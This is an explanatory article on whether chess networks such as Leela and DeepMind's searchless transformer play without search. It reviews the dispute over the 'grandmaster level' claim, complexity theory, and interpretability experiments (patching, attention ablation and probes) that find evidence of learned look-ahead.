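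The comparison adds more strength to some networks than to others. Moving from the policy method to the value method gained AlphaZero 215 points, T82 126 and BT4 92, while the older convolutional network that Monroe and colleagues tested gained 72. AlphaZero's accuracy on puzzles rose from 56.1% to 82.0%. One likely reason for the gains is that the comparison shortens the problem by one move. In the knight puzzle, the value head evaluates the position after the knight has given check on g6, when Black has one legal reply and mate follows, whereas the policy head has to find the sacrifice from the position before it.

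The value method can also take as long as a real search. Ruoss and colleagues evaluated the positions one by one, and T82's value method took 117 milliseconds per move on average. Leela's search with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and was 440 points stronger.

The objection therefore applies to the 2299 and 2466 figures, but not to the claim that strong play is possible without search. T82's policy head matched the transformer in the 2024 tournament, and BT4's has surpassed it, each using a single forward pass per move.

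### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

An early version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The title's claim was based on the network's rating of 2895 from 174 blitz games (games with a few minutes per player) against humans on Lichess. Its rating against other bots there was only 2299.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the grandmaster label. The international chess federation requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, and the post's author guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above the federation's. People also have to seek out and challenge a bot on Lichess, so its opponents are an unusual group. Ruoss and colleagues asked strong players to comment on the network's games but did not report any matches against them.

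Members of the DeepMind team replied in the comments that their bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of its 365 games against people ranging from beginners to grandmasters. They added that some opponents with low ratings were strong players using second accounts. The post's author accepted the answer and put a correction at the top of the post.

The network's blitz rating of 2895 against humans is also above the median grandmaster's on Lichess, which Bhaskar and colleagues give as 2730. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for its lower rating of 2299 against bots. First, humans resign lost positions while bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish a won game. Second, humans and bots on Lichess form nearly separate pools, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more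 reliably than humans do.

The games support the third explanation. The masters who reviewed them found that in most of the network's losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game the network, playing Black, took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White then pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened the white queen's path to it, and the network lost the bishop. A conventional engine searching only a few moves ahead would have avoided this. The masters also described the network's style as aggressive and optimistic, with sacrifices that were hard to answer even when unsound. This style works well against a human who is short of time.

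Blitz also favours a player that does not search. A commenter on the post pointed out that extra thinking time helps a human but not such a player, and asked for tests at tournament speed. Miłosz and colleagues noted in August 2026 that nobody had yet tested any of these networks in slow games, which is why they write "master" instead of "grandmaster". A match that the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler played against an older Leela network without calculation comes closer to such a test. In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, Sadler reports scoring 78% over 101 games, which implies a lead of about 220 rating points. He put the network at roughly 2450 to 2550 but called the estimate unreliable.

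The transformer had two aids that make its record slightly harder to interpret. The network could not see earlier positions, so its program checked whether the chosen move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Stockfish also helped it finish won games. Neither aid explains how the network reached winning positions against grandmasters.

Leela's developers complained that the first version of the DeepMind paper did not compare the transformer with Leela's networks, some of which were already stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested them on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. The newest networks clearly beat DeepMind's published scores with the value method, and BT4 beat them even with the policy method. However, the developers were judging their own work and used a different sample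 of puzzles. Monroe and colleagues later got similar results in games, but on puzzles they found BT4's policy head slightly weaker than the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues now state that Leela's networks are stronger without search. They add that they wanted to find out whether a network can approximate a search algorithm through supervised learning, not to build the best engine.

The evidence supports "grandmaster level" for blitz against humans. For slow games it remains a guess, and against engines the transformer is much weaker.

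### Why strength does not reveal the method

Only 1.3% of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles also occur in the training data. This rules out a memorised table of positions, but the network could still have memorised multi-move patterns, because a new position can consist entirely of familiar parts. The smallest transformer's rating dropped sharply in a harder test, where games started from an unfamiliar arrangement of pieces.

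Ratings have a different weakness as evidence. They reflect everything that helps a player win, and much of that is judgement rather than calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a drawn game against Stockfish in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated itself as seven pawns ahead. A Leela-type network with 243 million parameters gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. The network's advantage over a very deep search came from better judgement of the position, so it is not evidence that the network searches.

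*Transformer Progress*, from Leela Chess Zero, also gives direct evidence of shortcuts inside a strong network, BT4. It describes an attention head that picks out the enemy pieces able to move to a given square. In one position, the head wrongly included a knight on d4 among the pieces that could reach f6. The developers think the head selects pieces that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away from the square and are the same type as a piece that can reach it. The knight on d4 met both conditions because d4 is on a diagonal with f6 and another black knight could reach f6. The rule is usually right, and BT4 plays at master strength with it.

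The remaining gap in playing strength between the network and the search is also weak evidence against look-ahead, because a network that correctly worked out the next three moves in every position would still lose most of its games to an engine that searched much deeper.

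## What a single forward pass can compute

With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a chess position has some 27,000 possible lines of three moves (30 × 30 × 30). Leela's T82 has 15 layers, so information can pass between squares only 15 times before the network produces its output. Each layer updates all 64 squares at once, so how much a forward pass can search depends on how well the search divides into parallel work. If the network examined one line per layer, it would cover only 15 of the 27,000.

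The amount of arithmetic is not the obstacle. If T82 applies even half of its 109 million parameters to every square, it performs about 3.5 billion multiplications per forward pass, or about 130,000 for each of the 27,000 lines. Jenner and colleagues count about 1.5 million attention weights in a single pass, each of which could pass information between two squares.

The tighter limit is on the number of sequential steps. In MCTS, each simulation chooses its path using the results of earlier ones. In its basic form, a search of 400 simulations runs the network 400 times in a row, a chain of 6,000 layers, which a 15-layer network cannot reproduce step by step. Minimax is easier to parallelize. Its 27,000 evaluations don't depend on one another, and afterwards only three rounds of comparison remain, one for each move in the line. A few layers could do those comparisons if the network could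 store all the evaluations. But it has only 64 vectors, so each would need to store more than 400 evaluations along with everything else about its square.

A selective search examines far fewer lines. Three plausible moves at each turn give 27 lines after three moves, and forced replies, like Black's in the knight puzzle, reduce the number further. A network with fifteen layers could therefore look ahead along a few promising lines, but it probably couldn't search even three moves completely.

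### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so its results about chess concern a generalised game on an *n* by *n* board, with more pieces as *n* grows. *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) proves the claim in its title by showing that deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. This means that some algorithm can decide it in exponential time and that no other problem solvable in exponential time is harder, up to a polynomial factor in size.

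*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) sketches the proof. It starts from a game already known to be EXPTIME-complete, played with true-or-false variables, in which each player has a formula and loses if that formula is true after one of their own moves. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions that simulate this game, with a small group of pieces for each variable. If Black's losing formula is true on White's turn, white queens can leave these groups by exits that match the variables' values, and one of them gives checkmate. White can force a win in the chess position exactly when the first player can force one in the formula game.

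No family of value networks, one for each board size, can always predict the right result if the networks' size grows only polynomially with *n* (like *n*² or *n*¹⁰) and a fast program can write down their weights. If one could, a single forward pass would determine in polynomial time who can force a win, and no polynomial-time method can do that for an EXPTIME-complete problem. This holds for 15 layers or any other fixed number. The same limit applies to a perfect policy head wherever a player has to choose between a certain draw and an attack that may or may not win.

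The condition about the weights is necessary because the theorem alone does not rule out good weights that would take exponentially long to find. Results about all possible weights are much harder to prove. Lance Fortnow makes this point about P versus NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. To prove that P and NP differ, he writes, one would have to show that "every possible set of weights" fails on certain problems, and he sees no good way to do so.

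The chess theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Many other hardness results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that those results lost this support in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. The chess theorem does require dropping the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so that a win on a large board can take exponentially many moves. Under a version of the rule, games stay short enough that the proof no longer applies.

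None of this limits a network on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. The theorem describes how the required computation grows with *n*, not how much is needed at a fixed size. Shannon's dictionary, though impractical, would play perfectly on the ordinary board in one step. The theorem also concerns perfect play in the worst case, whereas training rewards a network for playing well in positions that tend to occur.

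### Short cuts through long computations

A large number of lines does not prove that a player has to search, either. *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) gives an example from a family of games related to Nim. The position consists of the numbers 5, 6, 7 and 8. Players take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from one of them, and whoever makes the last possible move wins. The number of positions grows exponentially as one adds more numbers, but a player can find the winner quickly by dividing each number by 4 and writing the remainders (1, 2, 3 and 0) in binary, as 01, 10, 11 and 00. If every column contains an even number of ones, as here, the player to move loses against correct play. If the 8 were a 9, the right-hand column would have three ones, and the player to move could win by taking 1 from the 9.

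In a later article, Fraenkel pointed out that Nim of moderate size has more possible moves than chess. A network trained on the results of a full search of such a game could learn the column rule and match the search perfectly without representing any future moves.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied how networks absorb a long computation. Their definition starts with a network with weights θ, which computes a function h_θ, and a slower procedure P that calls this network, perhaps many times, to reach an answer. New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if

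h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input *x*,

and the new network takes less time than the procedure on every input. The old and new networks belong to the same class, and the procedure may query the old network but not change it.

Tsilivis and colleagues mention Samuel's checkers program and AlphaGo Zero as examples of internalization, but chess networks do not meet the strict definition. It requires a network to agree with the search on every input, including positions that no sensible game would reach. T82's policy head is far weaker than its full engine, and the ChessBench networks often disagree with Stockfish. The ChessBench networks also fail the definition because Stockfish is a separate program that never calls them. Transfer from a separate program is usually called distillation.

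The definition leaves open how the fast network gets its answers. It could run the old steps one after another through its layers, or it could use a short cut. To find out, Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on semiautomata, devices with a fixed set of states in which each input symbol determines the next state. Most of theirs were counters that wrap around like a clock:

next state = (current state + input) mod *n*.

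The network receives 15, 20 or 25 inputs and has to give the final state. Four-layer networks trained on the final state alone failed. Networks whose training examples also included every intermediate state learned the task easily, but had to write out all the states before answering. The internalization runs started with these fuller examples, and the written states were then removed, starting with the earliest. Many of the resulting networks gave the final state immediately and were right on more than 95% of new input sequences.

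A four-layer network cannot do 25 additions if each layer does only one, and internalization sometimes succeeded with a single layer. Earlier research showed that every semiautomaton has shortcuts whose number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. For a counter, a network can add neighbouring inputs in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds for 25 inputs.

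Width helped more than depth. For a counter with seven states and 25 steps, Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers while holding the number of parameters roughly constant, at 5, 12 or 20 million. The 25-layer networks did poorly, even though they had enough layers to compute one step per layer. Counters with 11 or 13 states were harder to internalize than counters with 14, 15 or 16, probably because 11 and 13 are prime. A count modulo 15, unlike a count modulo 11, splits into a count modulo 3 and a count modulo 5, which a network can track in parallel.

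These short cuts were less reliable on inputs whose totals were skewed compared with those in training. Networks that wrote out every state lost little accuracy on such inputs, but in the runs that Tsilivis and colleagues tracked in detail, accuracy fell as training removed more of the written states. Extra depth helped the two-state counter on skewed inputs but not the counters with three or five states. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that their own trained transformers do not satisfy the strict definition of internalization.

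Tsilivis and colleagues prove that exact internalization is possible in one case. The task, called parity, is to say whether *k* particular bits of a longer input contain an odd number of ones, when the network has to discover which bits count. Each column in Fraenkel's game poses a similar question. Learning parity from the answers alone is thought to be hard for gradient-based methods. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write out the running parity after each relevant bit. As training removes these intermediate answers, it learns to give the last one directly, with high probability on every possible input. The finished network adds up the relevant bits and applies a built-in function that returns 1 for odd totals and 0 for even ones, rather than going through the *k* steps. In the experiments, the networks had to learn the corresponding operation themselves, which Tsilivis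 and colleagues consider the main reason for the networks' failures on unusual inputs.

Chess training resembles the version that failed, because its targets leave out the steps of the search. But it includes problems of every length, since the later positions of a combination are also training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues found that networks also learned from a single mixture of examples with long, short and no written working, so a gradual schedule may not be necessary. A mixture of near and distant mates might help a chess network in a similar way, even though its targets don't include the intermediate moves.

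### Search that small transformers have learned

Researchers have found step-by-step search, not only shortcuts, inside small transformers trained on artificial puzzles. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network to find paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the full correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The early choices can be hard because the network has to pick a branch at the root when the goal is at the far end of only one branch.

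The network works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, an attention head copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child. The network also copies the goal to the position where it will give its answer. In each later layer, the head looks up the parent of the last node it reached and adds it to the chain. If the correct path is 3, 8, 5, 12, the second layer finds node 5, the third finds node 8 and the fourth reaches the root, so the network can answer 8. Because the first layer only copies, a six-layer network can climb at most five edges.

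For more distant goals, the network climbs from several other nodes at once. It stores these partial paths at positions whose contents it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins the ones that overlap. When this is not enough, it uses a rule of thumb that favours children that have children of their own.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing the output of the head in a given layer with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The network did almost as well as before on paths of up to five edges. They also overwrote the stored partial paths, which had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The network therefore looks ahead to a limited depth and combines this with a heuristic on longer paths. It hardly performs internal search, because a tree has only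 one path to the goal and so no competing lines to evaluate.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs in which branches can rejoin, so several paths may lead to the goal. The network has to output the next vertex on any of these paths. It learned to record, in each vertex's vector, which other vertices are reachable from that vertex. For example, if vertex 1's record includes vertex 3, and vertex 3's record includes vertex 5, attention in the next layer copies vertex 3's record into vertex 1's, which then includes vertex 5. The network does this for all vertices at once, and each record can double in size with every layer. They found this path merging in almost all the examples they analysed from well-trained networks, but not in an untrained network.

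Whether a network learned the algorithm depended heavily on the training data. Random graphs rarely require a search of more than one or two steps, and a six-layer network trained on them did badly on longer searches. Another six-layer network did almost perfectly when its training examples covered all search lengths equally and couldn't be solved by a rule of thumb. A third network, trained on searches of up to 12 steps, could also solve searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones. It had more layers than its training examples required, so it could solve them without doubling its records at every layer.

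As the graphs grew, the share of successful training runs for eight-layer networks fell towards zero. On graphs of 31 vertices, larger networks did not learn the algorithm more reliably than smaller ones. Letting the network write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed but did not remove the difficulty with larger graphs.

Later work has made the role of depth more precise. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that one layer is enough to find paths in trees if the network can write out each step and run again. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backtracks. With one layer, the network's size (heads times vector length times numerical precision) must grow with the square of the number of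 vertices. With two, it needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of vertices. They proved that two-layer networks can learn this search from suitable data, again with written steps, and that more layers let each forward pass look further ahead. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer can tell whether two vertices are connected, up to a distance that triples with each layer.

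| Method | Maximum reach with *L* layers | 6 layers | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining from the goal alone (Brinkmann and colleagues) | *L* − 1 edges | 5 | 14 |
| Look-ahead during depth-first search (Ma and Sojoudi) | 1 + 2^(*L* − 3) steps | 9 | 4,097 |
| Connectivity (Ye and colleagues) | 3^*L* steps | 729 | 14,348,907 |

The last column applies the formulas to a network as deep as T82. Even the slowest method would cover a three-move combination in fewer layers than that network has, but the figures do not apply directly to chess. The input in the puzzles lists every edge of the graph, while a chess network receives one position and would have to generate all the others itself. Its 64 vectors also cannot represent thousands of positions separately. They can represent a smaller graph, whose vertices are the squares and whose edges are the moves that pieces can make between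 them. The rook's move from d4 to h4 is one such edge, and Leela has attention heads that follow these moves.

Path merging works because anyone who can get from A to B and from B to C can get from A to C. In chess, the opponent adds a further complication by choosing every second move, so a route to h4 is useful only if no reply spoils it. When the replies are forced, as in the knight puzzle, the problem becomes much more like finding a path. A network is therefore most likely to look ahead in forcing combinations.

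The training data may also influence whether a network learns look-ahead or heuristics. Ye and colleagues proved that training on graphs within their network's capacity moves it towards the exact algorithm, while training on graphs beyond its capacity moves it towards a heuristic that counts each vertex's connections. When they restricted the training data to graphs within capacity, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too. Chess training data has no such restriction and mixes short mates with quiet positions whose consequences lie dozens of moves away. If the result extends to chess, which nobody has proved, a network trained on both would probably learn some look-ahead for the short mates and heuristics for the quiet positions.

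## Evidence that Leela represents future moves

If Leela looks ahead in the knight puzzle, some part of the network must represent the rook's move to h4 before either side has moved. The policy head computes the present move from its source and target squares (where the piece starts and where it lands), so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves on such squares too. Information about the rook's move would then be on d4 or h4, even though h4 is still empty.

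"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela represents future moves by overwriting the network's vectors on single squares, setting attention weights to zero, and training a small classifier to read the future move from the vectors.

### The network

The network is T82, the 15-layer model that Ruoss and colleagues mistook for a convolutional network. Sandmann and colleagues confirm that it is a transformer, which matters here because a convolutional network has no attention weights to set to zero. It has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, and represents each square with a vector of 768 numbers.

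Leela's developers trained T82 on the results of searches guided by an earlier network, not on games T82 generated itself. It therefore learned any look-ahead it has by imitating those results.

Jenner and colleagues made one change to Leela, training it further until it gave the same output with or without the game's history. The original network receives the last eight positions of the game, but their experiments required artificial positions that have no history. In most positions the history hardly affected the original network's output, but in some it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. The modified network was as strong as the original, and the attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

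### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. In a post about the project, they write that their early results on tactical puzzles were noisy and the effects often small, probably because many such puzzles are easy to solve by rule of thumb. The results became much cleaner once they removed every puzzle that a weaker network could also solve.

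The weaker network was Little Demon 2, a convolutional network from the Leela project with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than T82. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Little Demon 2 gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% | Removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve |
| T82 gives each of the solver's moves at least 50% | Ensures that there is a known line to look for inside the network |
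| Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | Ensures that the reply is obvious, so that the 3rd move is predictable |

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Most of the others failed because Little Demon 2 could solve them. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles, not by checking which gave the best results.

Because the puzzles were selected as positions where look-ahead should be especially useful, the experiments cannot show that Leela uses it everywhere, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it does. They add in their post that the mechanisms they found seem "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

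The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the unfiltered ones, the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved, as the pawn does on g6. The effects described below are generally weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, roughly 3,800.

### Activation patching

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares hold important information. The technique needs both the original puzzle and a slightly altered, "corrupted" version in which the winning move no longer works.

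The experimenter runs the network on the corrupted board and saves all the vectors. The experimenter then runs it on the original board, but at one layer replaces the vector on one square with the saved vector for the same square and layer. The remaining layers run as usual. If the probability of the right move falls, the original vector contained information that distinguishes the two boards and that later layers use. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 places to patch.

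The corrupted board determines what the method can find. If the two boards are unrelated positions, almost every vector differs, and many parts of the network appear important. If an added enemy pawn attacks g6, patching mostly reveals how the network detects attacked squares. Jenner and colleagues wanted boards on which the move failed for a less obvious reason, so they again used Little Demon 2 to judge what was obvious.

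For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred legal alterations. Each one added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved another piece to an empty square. The program kept an alteration only if

- T82's probability for the original best move fell below 10%,
- Little Demon 2 rated that move almost as highly as before, and
- the position did not become much better for the solver, since the old move might then be worse only because, say, the solver could now capture a queen.

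From what was left, the program took the alteration that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ on h6. A piece there blocks the file between h4 and the black king on h8, so the rook no longer gives check and the sacrifice only loses a knight. The knight can still move to g6, the pawn can still take it, and the rook can still reach h4. A network that evaluated the knight move only by its immediate features would probably rate it about the same on both boards.

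### The target square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of each patch in log odds. For a move with probability *p*, the log odds are

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

A drop of *d* in the log odds divides the odds by e^*d*, whatever the starting probability. When Jenner and colleagues patched the 3rd move's target square in layer 10, the log odds of the right move fell by 1.88 on average. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the 1st move's target and the altered square, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average. The table converts these drops into probabilities and adds a drop of 1.5, the threshold they used in their attention experiments.

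| Drop in log odds | Odds divided by | A move at 50% falls to | A move at 90% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88 (3rd move's target square) | 6.6 | 13% | 58% |
| 0.55 (most important other square) | 1.7 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 (threshold for attention weights) | 4.5 | 18% | 67% |

The comparison favours the other squares, because the 0.55 comes from picking the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle. The 3rd move's target square is fixed in each puzzle, yet its average effect is still more than three times as large. With this many puzzles, random error is negligible (±0.04 and ±0.01).

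The square where patching has the largest effect changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, it is h6 in the early layers, necessarily, because that is where the boards differ. In the last layers it is g6, because the policy head reads the knight's move from there. In the middle layers it is h4, which nothing in the network's design requires. That square is empty on both boards, so its input is the same in both runs. By the middle layers, the network has moved some information about the obstacle on h6 to h4, the square from which the rook would have given mate, and its choice of the knight move depends on that information.

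This result depends partly on how the corrupted boards were chosen. An alteration that ruins the first move without making a weak network rate it lower often works by spoiling the follow-up. The patching result therefore shows where Leela stores the information that the follow-up works, but not that the 3rd move's target square would matter most for every kind of alteration.

When the 3rd move is a capture, a simpler explanation is that its target square might matter to a heuristic about the present board because it holds an enemy piece. Jenner and colleagues do not report captures and moves to empty squares separately. But the board has many other important pieces, and their squares are among those that averaged no more than 0.55. In the interview with Filan, Jenner gave this comparison as the reason for thinking that the target squares are not just heuristically important.

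Jenner also said in the interview that the effects are large where they occur but inconsistent, and that in some puzzles patching the 3rd move's target does nothing. Jenner and colleagues looked at some of these puzzles by hand and usually found a reasonable explanation, though Jenner conceded that the explanations might not convince others.

Repeating the patching with the value head, and measuring the log odds of a win instead of those of the right move, gives a similar pattern. Patching the activations at the square from which the mate would come also lowers Leela's estimated odds of winning. This is expected if Leela looks ahead, but it adds little independent support, because the policy and value heads both use the output of the same 15 layers.

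### No trace of the opponent's reply

A program that plays through a combination in order has to represent the opponent's reply before it can reach the follow-up. Patching showed no sign that Leela represents the reply. In most of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so patching that square can't distinguish the two moves. But when the reply lands on a different square, that square isn't unusually important.

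Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. They selected puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may not need much computation to find it. Patching may also be the wrong tool, because the method is meant to find interventions that reduce the first move's probability. Hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make that move look worse, and could make it look better.

There are signs that the network represents the opponent's replies. The post mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but Jenner and colleagues did not have time to study it for the paper. Cruz later used probes to find information about replies in the vectors, although patching again showed no direct role for the replies. Leela may still find a promising follow-up without working through the reply, which would usually give the same result in a forced line.

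The source squares of moves also had little effect. In the knight puzzle, this means that h4 matters but d4, where the rook starts, does not. Cruz also found that the network favours target squares, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why it does.

### Attention head L12H12

To find out how information gets from h4 to the squares of the knight's move, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. One had a much larger average effect than any other. They call it L12H12, for head 12 in layer 12. (The numbering starts at zero, so only two layers come after it.)

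One of L12H12's 4,096 weights determines how much information the head adds from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). That weight was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with the 0.02% expected if every weight were equally likely to be the largest.

Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one. The network has vectors for both squares from the start, and the head copies information from the later move's square to the earlier move's.

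Jenner and colleagues then ablated this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, by setting it to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to below 18%. The effect was much smaller when they instead removed the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 and kept this one, so general sensitivity to damage in that head can't explain the result.

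The order of these effects across layers is also consistent with look-ahead. The 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the 1st move's target square matters more.

Most of the information on the 3rd move's target square must, however, affect the output through routes other than L12H12. In almost 90% of puzzles, removing the weight reduced the log odds by less than 1.5, while patching that square reduced them by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads are involved.

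The head's role is also narrower than the phrase "backward in time" suggests. When the 1st and 2nd moves go to different squares, the result reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one. Jenner and colleagues checked whether the head carried information to the reply's square in these puzzles, but the weight for that connection mattered even less. They suspect the head has a different, less important function there. Cruz later found that the head matters more in combinations that end in mate than in others. L12H12 therefore seems to specialise in one kind of combination, in which the opponent captures a sacrificed piece and a decisive follow-up comes on another square.

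### Heads that follow the pieces

L12H12 can pass on the information that the 3rd move is good, but some other part of the network has to compute it. Jenner and colleagues suspected that this was done by heads whose attention weights follow the moves of the knight, bishop or rook. They had identified these piece-movement heads by inspecting attention weights in random positions, and found them spread fairly evenly across the layers. There are few if any heads for the queen, probably because the network handles its moves by combining rook and bishop heads. There seem to be separate heads for pawn moves and pawn captures.

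These heads are useful for processing the current board, where a rook head can identify the squares a rook attacks. The hypothesis was that they also compute what a piece would do after a future move. For example, if a rook lands on h4 on the 3rd move of a combination, the rook heads could carry information from h4 along its row and file to identify what the rook would attack from there.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues removed the weights through which the rook heads carry information out of the 3rd move's target square. They made one exception, for the weight leading to the square the rook would come from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They did the same with the knight heads when the 3rd move was a knight's move, and with the bishop heads when it was a bishop's. They used only puzzles with more than three moves in the solution, because otherwise there would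 be nothing left to analyse after the 3rd. (The knight puzzle is too short, as it ends in mate on that move.)

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. This share is much higher than the 10% for L12H12, but this intervention is also much larger. For a rook move, it removes about 1,800 weights across 29 heads.

Interventions of similar size had little effect when they removed the weights out of the same square in the heads for other piece types, or out of a random square in the heads for the correct piece type. The damage was severe only when both the square and the type of piece matched the future move. It is not obvious why a heuristic about the present board would depend on a rook's lines from a square where no rook stands. The experiment is therefore the paper's best evidence that Leela uses the position of a piece after a future move.

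It does not show what information the weights carry. Jenner and colleagues note that the heads probably also have many simpler functions, and disrupting those may cause some of the damage.

Later work on BT4 confirms that strong Leela networks contain parts of this kind. Lin and colleagues trained a simplified replacement for BT4's attention layers, made of many small components, only a few of which are active on any square. They then tested individual components against the rules of chess. In the sample, one knight component was active only on squares that the player's own knight could reach, and it was active on 61% of those squares. For a bishop component, 98.7% of the squares where it was active were ones the bishop could reach, and it was active on 85.8% of all such squares. This method is more systematic than picking out heads by eye, but it shows only that the components follow the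 pieces' moves, not that the network uses them to analyse future positions.

### Reading the third move from the vectors

The interventions show that the 3rd move's target square matters, but they don't show that the network encodes which move will be played. To test whether it does, Jenner and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal vectors.

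They modelled the probe on L12H12. An attention head computes a weight by transforming the vectors on two squares and multiplying the results together, and their probe does the same. If *t* is the target of the 1st move, the probe gives each square *y* on the board the score

score(*y*) = (U *h*_y) · (V *h*_t),

where *h*_y and *h*_t are the network's vectors on the two squares, and U and V are matrices that shorten each vector from 768 numbers to 32. Training adjusts only U and V and leaves the network alone. (The original formula also adds a constant to every score, which makes no difference to the ranking.) The scores, converted to probabilities, are the probe's prediction of where the 3rd move will land. Such a probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. A second probe of the same form takes the predicted target and finds the square from which the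 piece will come.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose through the layers and reached 92% after layer 12. The paper gives this figure for the 3rd move, but the corresponding graph shows accuracy for the move's target square. Sandmann and colleagues obtained 90% when they repeated the analysis on solved puzzles. They also ran all three kinds of experiment on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

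A probe can find patterns in its input that the network never uses, or compute much of the answer itself. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, where it reached 15% accuracy. Guessing randomly among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can extract some information from an untrained network, whose vectors still contain the position. But the other 77 percentage points of the probe's accuracy on T82 depend on what the network learned in training.

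This baseline is fairly easy to beat. Any trained chess network computes facts about the present board, such as which squares each side attacks, and a probe might combine these into a good guess about the follow-up. A probe on a trained network too weak to solve the puzzles would be a stricter comparison.

The high accuracy also depends on the selection of puzzles. Each has an obvious reply and a single winning follow-up, and T82 gives that follow-up a probability of at least 50% when the position arises. An ordinary position with several reasonable replies may have no single 3rd move to predict. The probe also receives the target square of the correct first move.

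A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. An intervention based on the probe would be stronger evidence, and Jenner and colleagues tried subtracting the direction it had found from the network's vectors. This often made the network play worse, but random changes to the vectors did similar damage. They also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela play a different move of their choosing. The argument that Leela uses the information the probe detects therefore rests on the patching and attention experiments, which point to the same squares.

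### Which hypotheses the results exclude

A memorised table was already an implausible explanation for Leela's play, and these results rule it out for the selected puzzles, because a lookup would not need information about h4 or the lines a rook could move along from there.

Heuristics about the present board cannot fully explain Leela's play in these puzzles. They might explain a large effect on the 3rd move's target square when it holds an enemy piece, but not an effect on empty squares like h4, or one that depends on which piece will move there. They may still determine the move in most ordinary positions, which the experiments did not cover.

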